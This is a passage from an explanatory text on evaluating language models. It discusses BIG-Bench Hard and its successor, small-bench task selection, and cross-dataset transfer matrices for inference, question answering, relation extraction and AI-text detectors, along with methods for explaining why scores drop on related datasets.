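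Some flaws remained after filtering. In the leaderboard's copy, one film question lists "Tetsuo" and "the Ironman" as separate options, although they are two halves of one film's title. The mistake doesn't affect the correct answer, but it adds an option that nobody would choose.

### What step-by-step prompting changed

When asked for an answer directly, GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other leading models of 2022 could not beat the average human rater on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Researchers then tried chain-of-thought prompting. Before each question, they put three worked examples that gave the reasoning before the answer, so that the model would also write out its steps. Scores rose considerably, though unevenly across models and tasks.

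Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, gained more than PaLM or OpenAI's InstructGPT and reached the highest average of the three. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute that average to large improvements on the algorithmic tasks. On tasks closer to everyday language, Codex gained little or got worse.

The models' parameters had not changed, so the tasks had been hard partly because of how experimenters prompted the models. BIG-Bench Hard selected tasks on which the models of 2022 did badly with the prompts then in use, much as SuperGLUE had selected tasks on which BERT did badly. Better prompting could therefore make up much of the shortfall before anyone trained a better model.

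Worked examples can raise a model's scores even when their reasoning is invalid, so higher scores do not show that the model has learned to reason correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the reasoning in the examples so that it no longer made sense but still ended in the right answer. In one example, the reasoning was that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". Across all 23 tasks, Codex's average score was highest with the valid examples, nearly as high with the invalid ones, and lowest when it answered directly, without reasoning.

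Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in the original prompts for at least three tasks. One prompt multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123 instead of 183, although 123 was the correct answer to the overall problem.

The experiment is good evidence that the validity of the examples did not raise the scores. It is weaker evidence about how Codex reached its answers, since a model can be given a bad argument and still produce a good one. The invalid examples also kept the layout of the valid ones and some correct statements about the order of operations. Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, and they wrote each invalid example once without tuning it.

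### Predicting scores from past experiments

Another way to shrink a suite is to drop tasks whose results one could predict from the rest. Ye and colleagues first asked how predictable BIG-bench results are. They collected 56,143 experiment records covering 51 models from six families: GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher and three families of Google's BIG-G models. Each record gives the model family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the score on a scale from 0 to 1. They treated every subtask as a separate task, which turned the 134 tasks into 313.

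They then trained several statistical methods to predict the score from the other four entries. The simplest adds the average of all scores, an adjustment for the model and an adjustment for the task. It assumes that a better model is better by the same amount on every task. A small neural network and a method based on decision trees predicted scores much more accurately. Both could use the parameter count as a number, whereas the simplest method treats different sizes of a model as unrelated models.

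Ye and colleagues measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(ȳ − y)²

Here y is a true score, ŷ is the predicted score and ȳ is the average of the true scores. R² is 1 if every prediction is perfect and 0 if every prediction is simply the average. On a random tenth of the records, the neural network's R² was above 0.95, with a typical error of just under 0.05, or five percentage points.

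That test is easy, because the training records often include nearly the same experiment. For example, the network may be able to predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples from the same model's scores with one and with three. Ye and colleagues therefore made the test harder in stages. In the hardest version, they held out every result of certain model families on certain tasks. R² fell to 0.86, so the unexplained share of the variation rose from under 5% to 14%. If the held-out scores vary about as much as the others, the typical error rose from roughly five points to eight.

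Even in the hardest version, the network was trained on results for the held-out model families on other tasks, and for other families on the held-out tasks. If PaLM's results on an arithmetic task are missing, for example, the network predicts them from PaLM's results on other tasks and GPT-3's results on that task. It does not have to predict scores on a task for which there are no results from any model.

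The same limit applies to tasks on which small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed. One of these, a modified form of arithmetic, was among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect that the network's training records already included the jump, either for other models or for the same model with a different number of examples. Without such records, the network often overestimated performance and predicted several sudden improvements that did not happen. Results were also harder to predict for larger models than for smaller ones, a drawback for a method meant to save work on new models.

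### Small-bench: keeping the informative tasks

Predicting missing scores is still useful to a developer with a new model family and a limited budget. Ye and colleagues define "small-bench" as the subset of a given size that best predicts a new family's scores on all the other tasks. They compared subsets of 4 to 42 tasks by running the new family on each subset, predicting its scores on the remaining tasks and computing R² for the predictions. To avoid choosing a subset that happened to suit one family, they averaged R² over 30 ways of setting aside two of the six families, one for tuning and one for testing.

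There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. One search method drew 5,000 subsets at random and kept the best. Another grouped tasks that the neural network had learned to treat alike and took the most typical task from each group. A refined version of the grouping method considered only tasks that often appeared in good random subsets.

The best of the 5,000 random eight-task subsets recovered the remaining scores about as well as BIG-Bench Hard, which Ye and colleagues count as 24 tasks. Random subsets of 16 tasks did as well on average, without any search for the best one.

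A third as many tasks can be as informative because tasks overlap. If scores on two tasks rise and fall together across models, running the second task adds little information. The grouping method avoids such pairs, and it matched or beat the best of the 5,000 random subsets even though it was not optimised for recovering scores. BIG-Bench Hard's filters did not account for overlap. They also removed every task that models did well on, and a weak model's scores on very hard tasks are probably a poor guide to its scores on easy ones, because weak models of different quality all score near chance on the hard tasks.

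In an example from Ye and colleagues, the scores recovered from BIG-Bench Hard wrongly put a BIG-G model with two billion parameters ahead of GPT-3 Large. GPT-3 Large was ahead on the full BIG-bench, and a small-bench of 24 tasks captured this more accurately.

BIG-Bench Hard was built to test the strongest models, and the comparison does not count against it for that purpose. Ye and colleagues recommend choosing tasks by hand when an evaluator has a particular question. A subset that recovers averages well can also miss the one task on which a new model is unusually bad, because the prediction for that task is based on earlier models' results.

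Six families is also a small sample, and all of them date from 2022 or earlier. The search could be repeated with newer models, but the eight tasks it found may no longer be informative if newer models have saturated them.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard: replacing each task

By early 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of BIG-Bench Hard's tasks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which had run 4,576 models on BIG-Bench Hard and five other benchmarks, stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Kearns reports that the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because it did not measure improvements in reasoning and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps.

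High scores did not always require the intended skill. In the geometric-shapes task, the model reads a path in SVG, a format that describes drawings as text. The letter M moves the pen to a point, and each L draws a straight line to the next one. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) reports that a path with three line commands always meant "triangle", so a model could take a shortcut by counting the letters and ignoring the coordinates. The same shortcut solves an item that Kearns reproduces, which has eight line commands and the answer "octagon". Counting does not distinguish a rectangle from a kite, since both have four sides, and it would fail on a triangle with an extra point halfway along one side. A test of geometry would need many cases like these, where counting is not enough.

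Another weakness was that models could get many answers right by guessing. Eight of the 19 tasks in Kearns's data have only two options, so chance accuracy on them is 50%. Many problems were also short. The easiest version of tracking shuffled objects has three people, three balls and three swaps, so it does little to distinguish a model that can track a few changes from one that can track fifty.

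BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 earlier tasks with a harder one meant to test a similar skill. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) describes the new tasks as requiring long chains of deduction, keeping track of objects and times over long texts, and learning new rules from examples. Each task has 200 problems, except disambiguation, which has 120, for a total of 4,520.

At release, the best general-purpose model answered 23.9% of the problems correctly, and the best model specialised in reasoning answered 54.2%. The benchmark also reports a harmonic mean over the tasks, which falls sharply if a model does badly on any of them. With accuracies of 90 and 10 on two tasks, the ordinary mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 18. On a harmonic mean adjusted for zero scores, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. The general-purpose model's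 much lower harmonic mean shows that it did very badly on some tasks.

Scores have since risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports 74.4% for the largest Gemma 4 model, which has 31 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before answering. The 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, Gemma 3, scored 19.3%. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, about the same as the best reasoning model when the benchmark was released.

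The strongest models probably have less room to improve on the benchmark than these figures suggest, because the 31-billion-parameter model ranked only 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Prior exposure to the test probably does not explain most of the gain. Google DeepMind filtered benchmark items out of the training data, and the pretraining data ends in January 2025, before the benchmark appeared, though later stages of training may have used newer material.

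The benchmark can also be too hard to be useful. In *ReSyn* (2026), which trains models on automatically generated reasoning problems, a model of about seven billion parameters scored lower than a rule that always gives the most common answer to each task. Training raised the model's accuracy by about 27% in relative terms, but only to 14.29%, which implies that it started at about 11%.

BIG-Bench Hard is close to saturation for the best models but still separates small ones. *Don't Train It, Write It*, a November 2026 paper on adding abilities to small models, uses six of its subtasks. The paper also gives scores on the leaderboard's version of the whole suite, which rescales each subtask so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. An accuracy of 60% on a two-option subtask becomes 20. On this scale, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 19.8 and one with seven billion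 scores 34.9.

A model can also score low on the harder suite for reasons other than lacking the skill being tested. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the model's answer was whichever option it rated most probable, so it always gave one. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the model writes a text and a program looks for the answer in it. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports that this search failed 58.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model that produced very long outputs and scored 19.1%. For Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote much shorter texts and scored 20.3%, the search failed 4.3% of the time.

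The two models look equally good by accuracy. But among the outputs in which the program found an answer, GPT-OSS was right about 46% of the time and Llama about 21%. GPT-OSS's outputs with no detected answer probably came mostly on the harder problems, in which case this comparison overstates its advantage. Still, an evaluator could not tell from the accuracies alone whether GPT-OSS had reasoned badly or had often failed to state an answer in a form the program could find.

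## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Even a suite of 200 tasks usually has only one dataset per task, so its scores cannot show whether a system has learned a task or only one dataset's version of it. To find out, an evaluator needs to test the system on other datasets for the same task, gathered in different ways, and can collect the results in a cross-dataset matrix.

### Filling in the matrix

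The evaluator chooses several datasets for one task, converts their labels to a common scheme, trains one system on each dataset and tests every system on all of them. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

Aligning labels across datasets can be awkward. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained inference models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other datasets. Some of these had only two labels, entailment and not-entailment, so the team summed a model's neutral and contradiction scores to get its not-entailment score. Another dataset had no contradictions, so they ignored the model's contradiction score.

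The problem is worse in relation extraction, where a system labels how two marked names in a sentence are related, for instance that one is the other's birthplace. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, compared a dataset with three labels for places of birth to one with a single label. They had to merge the three, so the matrix cannot show whether a system still makes the finer distinction on new data. In one dataset, the leftover label meant that the names were unrelated, while in another it could also cover relations missing from the dataset's list.

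Training sets should also be about the same size, or a row may look good only because its dataset is large. *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) therefore used exactly 75,000 examples from each of its large datasets.

Choosing settings after seeing the test answers can make transfer look better than it is. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written Chinese text, which give each text a score and call it AI-written if the score is above a threshold. For every cell of its matrices, the benchmark uses the threshold that works best on the labelled test items. Someone running a detector on new, unlabelled texts can't choose a threshold this way and will probably get lower accuracy.

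### Reading the matrix

The accuracies below are for BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, and come from *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018). SICK has no row because it was too small to train on, and a dash marks an untested combination.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
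|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 90.6 | – | 59.1 |

The diagonal cells, 90.4 and 84.0, are the in-distribution scores that papers usually report. Each row shows one system's scores across the tests, so somebody who already has that system can see how much it loses on other data. The SNLI-trained system scores 14.9 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, and 33.5 points lower on SICK.

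A row does not show why the score fell, since the new test may be harder. Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem because the test stays the same and only the training data changes. BERT scores 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI after training on SNLI (75.5) than after training on MultiNLI itself (84.0).

The two readings are connected. Write a(i, j) for the score of a system trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j. Then

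a(i, i) − a(i, j) = [a(j, j) − a(i, j)] + [a(i, i) − a(j, j)]

The left side is the drop along the row. The first bracket is the loss within the column, and the second is the difference between the two diagonal cells, a rough measure of how much easier dataset i is than the other dataset. From SNLI to MultiNLI, the drop of 14.9 is a column loss of 8.5 plus a difference of 6.4. From MultiNLI to SNLI, the drop is only 3.6, which is a column loss of 10.0 minus the same 6.4.

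The choice between row and column comparisons matters when a matrix is asymmetric, meaning that transfer looks better in one direction than the other. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared drops along rows and concluded that training on MultiNLI's several genres helps. But for all six models they tested, the column loss is slightly larger after training on MultiNLI than after training on SNLI. Much of MultiNLI's apparent advantage comes from SNLI being the easier test.

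Comparing systems on the same test set can also mislead, because shortcuts raise the score of the system trained on that dataset. A system trained on another dataset may score ten points lower on SNLI's test set than one trained on SNLI, partly because it hasn't learned the shortcuts that work on SNLI.

### Early results for inference

The six models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested were among the best of 2017 and 2018. Their accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points when they were tested on a new dataset. BERT did far better than the others between SNLI and MultiNLI. For example, after training on MultiNLI, it scored 80.4% on SNLI, and no other model scored above 69.1%. Its advantage almost disappeared on SICK, where the models trained on SNLI all scored between 53.1% and 56.9%. SICK's stricter notion of contradiction may partly explain these scores.

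Zhang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other datasets. BERT was the only model whose average accuracy on those datasets exceeded 60%.

| Method | SNLI | Average of 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 32.8 | 47.1 |
| Hypothesis only | 66.9 | 45.8 |
| Random forest | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| LSTM | 72.7 | 49.0 |
| DiSAN | 84.3 | 52.1 |
| InferSent | 83.7 | 52.7 |
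| ESIM | 87.5 | 56.0 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 62.2 |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used 19 handcrafted features, including measures of word overlap. On average across the other datasets, it beat three neural networks that had outscored it on SNLI by 19 to 30 points. Its average was only 0.8 points below its SNLI score, but that score was poor, so the small drop does not by itself show that the method is good. The method that sees only the hypothesis did well on SNLI but fell below the most-frequent-label baseline elsewhere, as expected of a method that can only use shortcuts.

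The experiment included no systems trained on the other 14 datasets, so it cannot show whether a low score reflects a difficult test or poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues also tried five ways of discouraging a simple neural network from relying on the hypothesis alone. All five lowered its accuracy on SNLI and raised its average on the other datasets, so an evaluator with only SNLI's test set would have rejected them all. The most successful raised the average from 49.4 to 52.7, while SNLI accuracy fell from 79.6 to 71.3.

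Later pretrained models transferred better. In *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) trained several of these models on SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI. BERT-base scored 73.5 on MultiNLI and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with improved pretraining, scored 85.0, although their SNLI scores were only two points apart. RoBERTa-large did about as well as a BERT-base model trained on MultiNLI itself. The models' ranking also changed little from one dataset to another.

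### Training on several datasets

Question answering offers more variety, because researchers have built many datasets in which the system copies the answer from a passage. The matrix below shows Talmor and Berant's BERT results on five of them, as the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. Crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD and HotpotQA questions about Wikipedia and the NewsQA questions about news articles. SearchQA and TriviaQA combine trivia questions with snippets from web searches.

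| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

Systems transfer best between datasets of the same kind. The SearchQA-trained system scores 53.2 on TriviaQA, which is 88% of the score from training on TriviaQA. The SQuAD-trained system gets 16% of the score on SearchQA that training on SearchQA gives. Talmor and Berant measure how close two datasets are by adding the fractions for both directions, which gives 1.63 for SearchQA and TriviaQA and 0.46 for SQuAD and SearchQA.

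The source of the passages affects scores even when the questions stay the same. TriviaQA's questions come with either Wikipedia pages or Google search snippets. When tested with the snippets, a system trained with the Wikipedia pages scored 48.4, while one trained with the snippets scored 60.7.

Testing how easily a classifier can tell datasets apart may help predict transfer losses before training the main model. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections of chatbot conversations a user's messages came from. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. Collections that were easier to tell apart also showed larger transfer losses when the researchers trained models on them to imitate users.

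An evaluator often doesn't know what data a system will meet, and so cannot pick the closest training set. Talmor and Berant therefore trained BERT on a mixture of 15,000 examples from each of the five large datasets, keeping the total at 75,000, and tested it on five smaller datasets outside the mixture. On four of the five, the best single training set did slightly better than the mixture, but which set was best varied. For example, TriviaQA was best for questions typed into Google, and HotpotQA for DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic. Averaged over all five test datasets, the mixture scored 20.7, while the highest average for any single training set was 18.7.

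Increasing the mixture from about 37,000 to 375,000 examples from the same five sources also raised the average, but only from 19.1 to 22.5. Training on each target dataset's own examples gave 36.1, so the mixture had made up only a small part of the difference.

Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples from the target dataset can greatly improve a system's score. WikiHop's questions are pairs of a name and a database relation instead of ordinary sentences. None of the systems trained on a single other dataset scored above 12.6 on it, but fine-tuning them on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples raised the best score to about 50. Most of the original deficit therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the questions.

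A competition in the same year tested mixed training on a larger scale. For the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 question-answering datasets to one format. Ten teams trained systems on the same six datasets and were tested on the other 12, six of which the organisers kept secret until the end. Scores were F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Baidu's winning system averaged 72.5 on the 12 datasets, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT baseline. On the six training datasets, the two systems scored 84.1 and 76.3 respectively.

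Since every team had the same six datasets, the competition could not measure how much mixing gains over a single dataset. It did yield some advice about how to mix:

- A team from Hong Kong found that each of the six known target datasets resembled one or two of the training datasets, so leaving any out risked hurting some target.
- The same team got better results from shuffling all the examples together than from presenting one dataset after another.
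- Apple's team found that SearchQA and TriviaQA transferred poorly by themselves, and that using fewer examples from them improved the overall score.

The choice of pretrained model seems to have mattered more than any of this. The three best entries all used XLNet instead of BERT. The organisers also fine-tuned their baseline on examples from each of the six known target datasets. This raised its average score on those datasets by 4.6 points, but the baseline caught up with Baidu's system, which had not trained on any of them, on only one.

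### Variety without more data

A mixture of datasets usually contains both more examples and more kinds of text, so its benefit could come from either. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, give some evidence that variety matters by itself. They created about 685,000 inference examples by having one language model write premises in 38 kinds of text, such as recipes, legal documents and product reviews, and another add hypotheses and labels.

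They then trained T5, a family of pretrained models from Google, on this data and on three existing datasets: MultiNLI; ANLI, which people wrote to fool a model; and WANLI, which people and a language model produced together. They tested the models on 11 datasets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve (AUC) times 100. This is the percentage chance that a system ranks a random consistent pair above a random inconsistent one, so guessing scores 50.

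| Training data | T5 small (60 million parameters) | T5 large (770 million) | T5 XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic data | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The smaller models did better when trained on the synthetic dataset than on the three existing datasets combined. Size can hardly explain the difference, because the existing datasets together are nearly as large as the synthetic one, and a sample of the synthetic data the size of MultiNLI worked about as well as the whole. The largest model did just as well when trained on the existing datasets combined, perhaps because large models get enough variety from pretraining.

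Data made for the purpose still did better. A synthetic dataset built specifically for checking factual consistency brought the largest model to 88.1.

Hosseini and colleagues also report an asymmetry between MultiNLI and ANLI that difficulty alone doesn't explain. On MultiNLI, the largest model scored 92.1 after training on MultiNLI and 90.0 after training on ANLI, a loss of 2.1 points. On ANLI, it scored 73.4 after training on ANLI and 55.4 after training on MultiNLI, a loss of 18.0 points. Training on ANLI's adversarial items therefore prepared the model for MultiNLI's ordinary ones much better than the reverse. For the smallest model, the losses were 13.0 points on MultiNLI and 17.0 on ANLI.

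### Detecting AI-written text

The matrix is now used to test detectors of AI-written text, which universities may rely on when they accuse students of cheating. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of classifier on measurable features of a text, such as the number of paragraphs, using datasets from two competitions, PAN and COLING. The table gives F1 scores times 100, with AI-written text as the positive class.

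| Method | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

Detectors trained on PAN score 19 to 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN, while those trained on COLING score almost as well on PAN as on COLING, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety makes detectors more robust, but add that COLING may simply be the harder test.

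Comparing results within each column, where the test set is the same, supports the second explanation. On COLING, the PAN-trained support vector machine is within 0.2 points of the COLING-trained one, and the PAN-trained logistic regression is slightly better than its COLING-trained counterpart. On PAN, the COLING-trained detectors are 13 to 19 points behind the PAN-trained ones. Transfer from COLING to PAN, which had seemed stronger, is therefore weaker by this comparison than transfer from PAN to COLING.

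Transfer in both directions looks poor compared with a trivial baseline. About 64% of PAN's texts and 63% of COLING's test texts are AI-written, so a detector that always answers "AI" has an F1 of about 78 on PAN and 77 on COLING. Most of the transfer scores are close to this baseline, and so are the scores for detectors trained and tested on COLING. The COLING-trained random forest wrongly labelled 2,753 of 3,720 human-written COLING texts as AI-written. A matrix for such detectors should therefore also include how often they make this error.

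Other detector studies suggest that a new kind of text is often a bigger obstacle than a new AI model. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers in one dataset had an AUC of at least 0.976 on text from five unfamiliar models when the questions came from the same dataset. A DeBERTa detector with the same training fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 on a second dataset, which is close to guessing. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) kept the AI model and prompt style the same and changed only the kind of text, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar text still did much worse on other kinds.

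### Clean labels, and models without a training dataset

Arzt and colleagues compared three relation-extraction datasets, testing both fine-tuning and prompting with LLaMA 3.1, an open eight-billion-parameter model from 2024. The scores below are F1 averaged over the relations. Dashes mark combinations outside the main comparison, and the last column covers four relations instead of six.

| How LLaMA learned the task | NYT | TACRED-RE | Biographical |
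|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on NYT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on TACRED-RE | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned on Biographical | – | – | 0.79 |
| Five examples from NYT | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Five examples from TACRED-RE | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Five examples from Biographical | – | – | 0.53 |
| No examples | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

People labelled the sentences in TACRED-RE, while a program labelled those in NYT. The program looked up pairs of names from newspaper articles in a database and treated a sentence containing both names as expressing the relation listed there. A sentence about a man dying at his home in Warsaw is therefore labelled as giving his place of birth. LLaMA trained on NYT learned to reproduce such labels, so it got the highest score in the table on NYT's test set but scored poorly on other datasets. On Biographical, which neither system had trained on, the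 system trained on TACRED-RE scored 0.69 and the one trained on NYT scored 0.30.

Arzt and colleagues blame NYT's noisy labels, since both datasets consist largely of news. That seems likely, but TACRED-RE also has more varied sentences, and the team fine-tuned each system only once. Labelling errors do not always do this much harm. In a sample of the synthetic inference data that transferred well, the labels matched the majority of three human judges only about 80% of the time. Many of those disagreements concerned borderline cases, whereas NYT's errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. The evidence that varied training data helps is stronger than the evidence that clean labels help, because the inference experiment held the amount of data roughly constant, while no experiment here changed only label quality.

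The bottom row of the table has no diagonal cell because LLaMA without examples has no single training dataset for the task. The row therefore has no in-distribution score to compare its other scores with, and the 0.31 on NYT might be due to difficult sentences, faulty labels or an unclear prompt. An evaluator can still compare LLaMA without examples with a system fine-tuned on the target dataset or on another one. On TACRED-RE, LLaMA scored 0.58 without examples, which was higher than its score after fine-tuning on NYT or with five NYT examples in the prompt.

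Examples in the prompt can come from different datasets, so they again provide something like the rows of the matrix. Five examples from Biographical raised LLaMA's score on that dataset from 0.24 to 0.53, but five from NYT or TACRED-RE raised it nearly as much. Most of the gain seems to have come from seeing any examples of the task, not from learning Biographical's conventions. Scores varied by 0.02 to 0.07 between different sets of five examples, so the small differences between sources may be due to chance.

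As with any prompted model, an evaluator cannot be certain that the off-diagonal cells are out-of-distribution, because all three datasets existed before LLaMA 3.1.

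## Finding out why a score drops on a related dataset

Suppose a system trained on dataset A scores 90 on A and 65 on B, another dataset for the same task. A second system, built with the same approach but trained on B, scores 80 on B. Like the drops in the cross-dataset matrix, the first system's 25-point drop splits into 10 points due to B's difficulty (90 − 80) and 15 points lost in transfer (80 − 65).

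In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) call the 25-point gap the source drop, the 15-point gap the target drop and the 10-point gap the in-domain difference. They computed these three figures for more than 14,000 shifts from one kind of text to another, across seven tasks, and found that a harder target often explained a large source drop.

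The two parts can have opposite signs. If the system trained on B had scored only 60 on B, training on A would have worked better than training on B, and the drop would be the 30 points lost to B's difficulty minus the 5 gained by training on A. A system can also gain points on a new dataset and still transfer badly, as the logistic-regression detector of AI-written text did when moved from COLING to PAN.

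The split assumes that 80 is a fair measure of how hard B is. If B has few training examples, 80 is too low, and more data might change the split to 5 and 20. Shortcuts in B have the opposite effect. If 8 of the 80 points come from shortcuts that work only on B, the system trained on B would score 72 without them, and the split would be 18 and 7. The calculation also requires a training set for B, which many test collections lack.

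With prompted models, an evaluator can instead vary the source of the examples in the prompt. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with two OpenAI models in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. On SemEval, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 65.3 with examples from Amazon reviews and 66.8 with examples from SemEval itself. Text-davinci-003 scored higher with the Amazon examples (68.9) than with the SemEval ones (65.1). Taking the examples from a different dataset therefore explains little of these models' difficulty with tweets.

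### Naming what changed

The 15 points lost in transfer still need an explanation. The GenBench taxonomy, which Hupkes and colleagues used to classify 619 experiments, provides names for the possible changes and describes a generalisation test on five axes.

| Axis | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why run the test? | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic (has the model learned the intended task?), fairness |
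| Generalisation type | What should the model cope with? | New combinations of known parts, new grammatical structures, tasks, languages, domains, or changes that should not matter (robustness) |
| Shift type | What differs between the two sets of data? | Covariate, label, full, assumed |
| Shift source | Where does the difference come from? | Natural data, natural data split in a special way, generated data on one side, generated data on both |
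| Shift locus | Between which stages does it occur? | Training and test, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and training, pretraining and test |

A covariate shift changes only the inputs, as when the text is unfamiliar. A label shift changes the labelling rule, and a full shift changes both.

When a shortcut fails, there has usually been a covariate shift as well. Each sentence pair keeps its correct label, but pairs on which the shortcut works become rarer. An evaluator who identifies a covariate shift therefore still doesn't know whether the system failed because the vocabulary was new or because it had relied on a shortcut. Finding out takes further checks, and it makes sense to begin with the easiest.

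### Comparing the labelling rules

An evaluator can start by comparing the two datasets' annotation guidelines. Annotators can disagree even when the definitions are as short as SNLI's. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) discusses the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Strictly, the pair is neutral, because the actor may also have helped the judge. But the premise suggests that the actor did not help, so an annotator could reasonably choose contradiction.

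Converting labels to a common scheme can create further differences. Yuan and colleagues reduced several collections of online comments to two labels, toxic and benign. Some tweets in the HSOL collection were marked as offensive but not hateful, and they counted these as toxic. Implicit Hate labels tweets only as hateful or not hateful, so a merely offensive tweet there presumably counts as benign. A T5 model trained on news-site comments scored 76.0 on HSOL and 63.8 on Implicit Hate. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower score to hate expressed indirectly, but the different boundary between toxic and benign may have contributed.

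Guidelines can reveal a conflict but not how much it lowers the score. To estimate that, people can relabel a sample of B by A's rule. If the A-trained system's score then rises from 65 to 70, the difference in rules accounts for about 5 points of the 15-point drop. Matching guidelines do not rule out a label shift, since two groups of workers may interpret the same instructions differently.

It is safer to collect new data using the same labelling procedure. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, the question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. They kept the original instructions, interface and worker requirements, but varied the source of the passages. One set used Wikipedia again, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then used these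 sets to test over 100 models that other teams had submitted to SQuAD's leaderboard.

The new Wikipedia set served as a control, because a change in the text is only one of three things that can separate an old score from a new one:

old score − new score = (old score − expected score on fresh data of the old kind) + (expected score on the old kind − expected score on the new kind) + (expected score on the new kind − new score)

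The first bracket is positive if researchers have adapted their models to the old test set by using it repeatedly, or if contamination has inflated the old score. The second is the effect of the new kind of data, and the third is sampling error, about 0.6 points either way on the new Wikipedia set. Scores on that set differed from the originals by only 1.5 F1 points on average. The best models lost slightly more than weak ones, but their new scores kept rising in line with the old ones. If the latest gains had come from adapting to the old test set, the new scores would have levelled off. So neither years of reuse nor small changes in the collection procedure could explain the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon.

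### Testing people on both datasets

If people also do worse on the related dataset, its items may be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Miller and colleagues practised on 500 training questions with the reference answers, then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves. They scored 95.1 on the original data, about the same as the best model.

| New test set | Average drop for models (F1 points) | Drop for people (F1 points) |
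|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Bad questions or reference answers can explain only a small part of the models' drop on Amazon reviews. People scored 2.7 points lower on new Wikipedia passages and only another 0.3 points lower on Amazon reviews, while the models' scores fell about 16 points between those two datasets.

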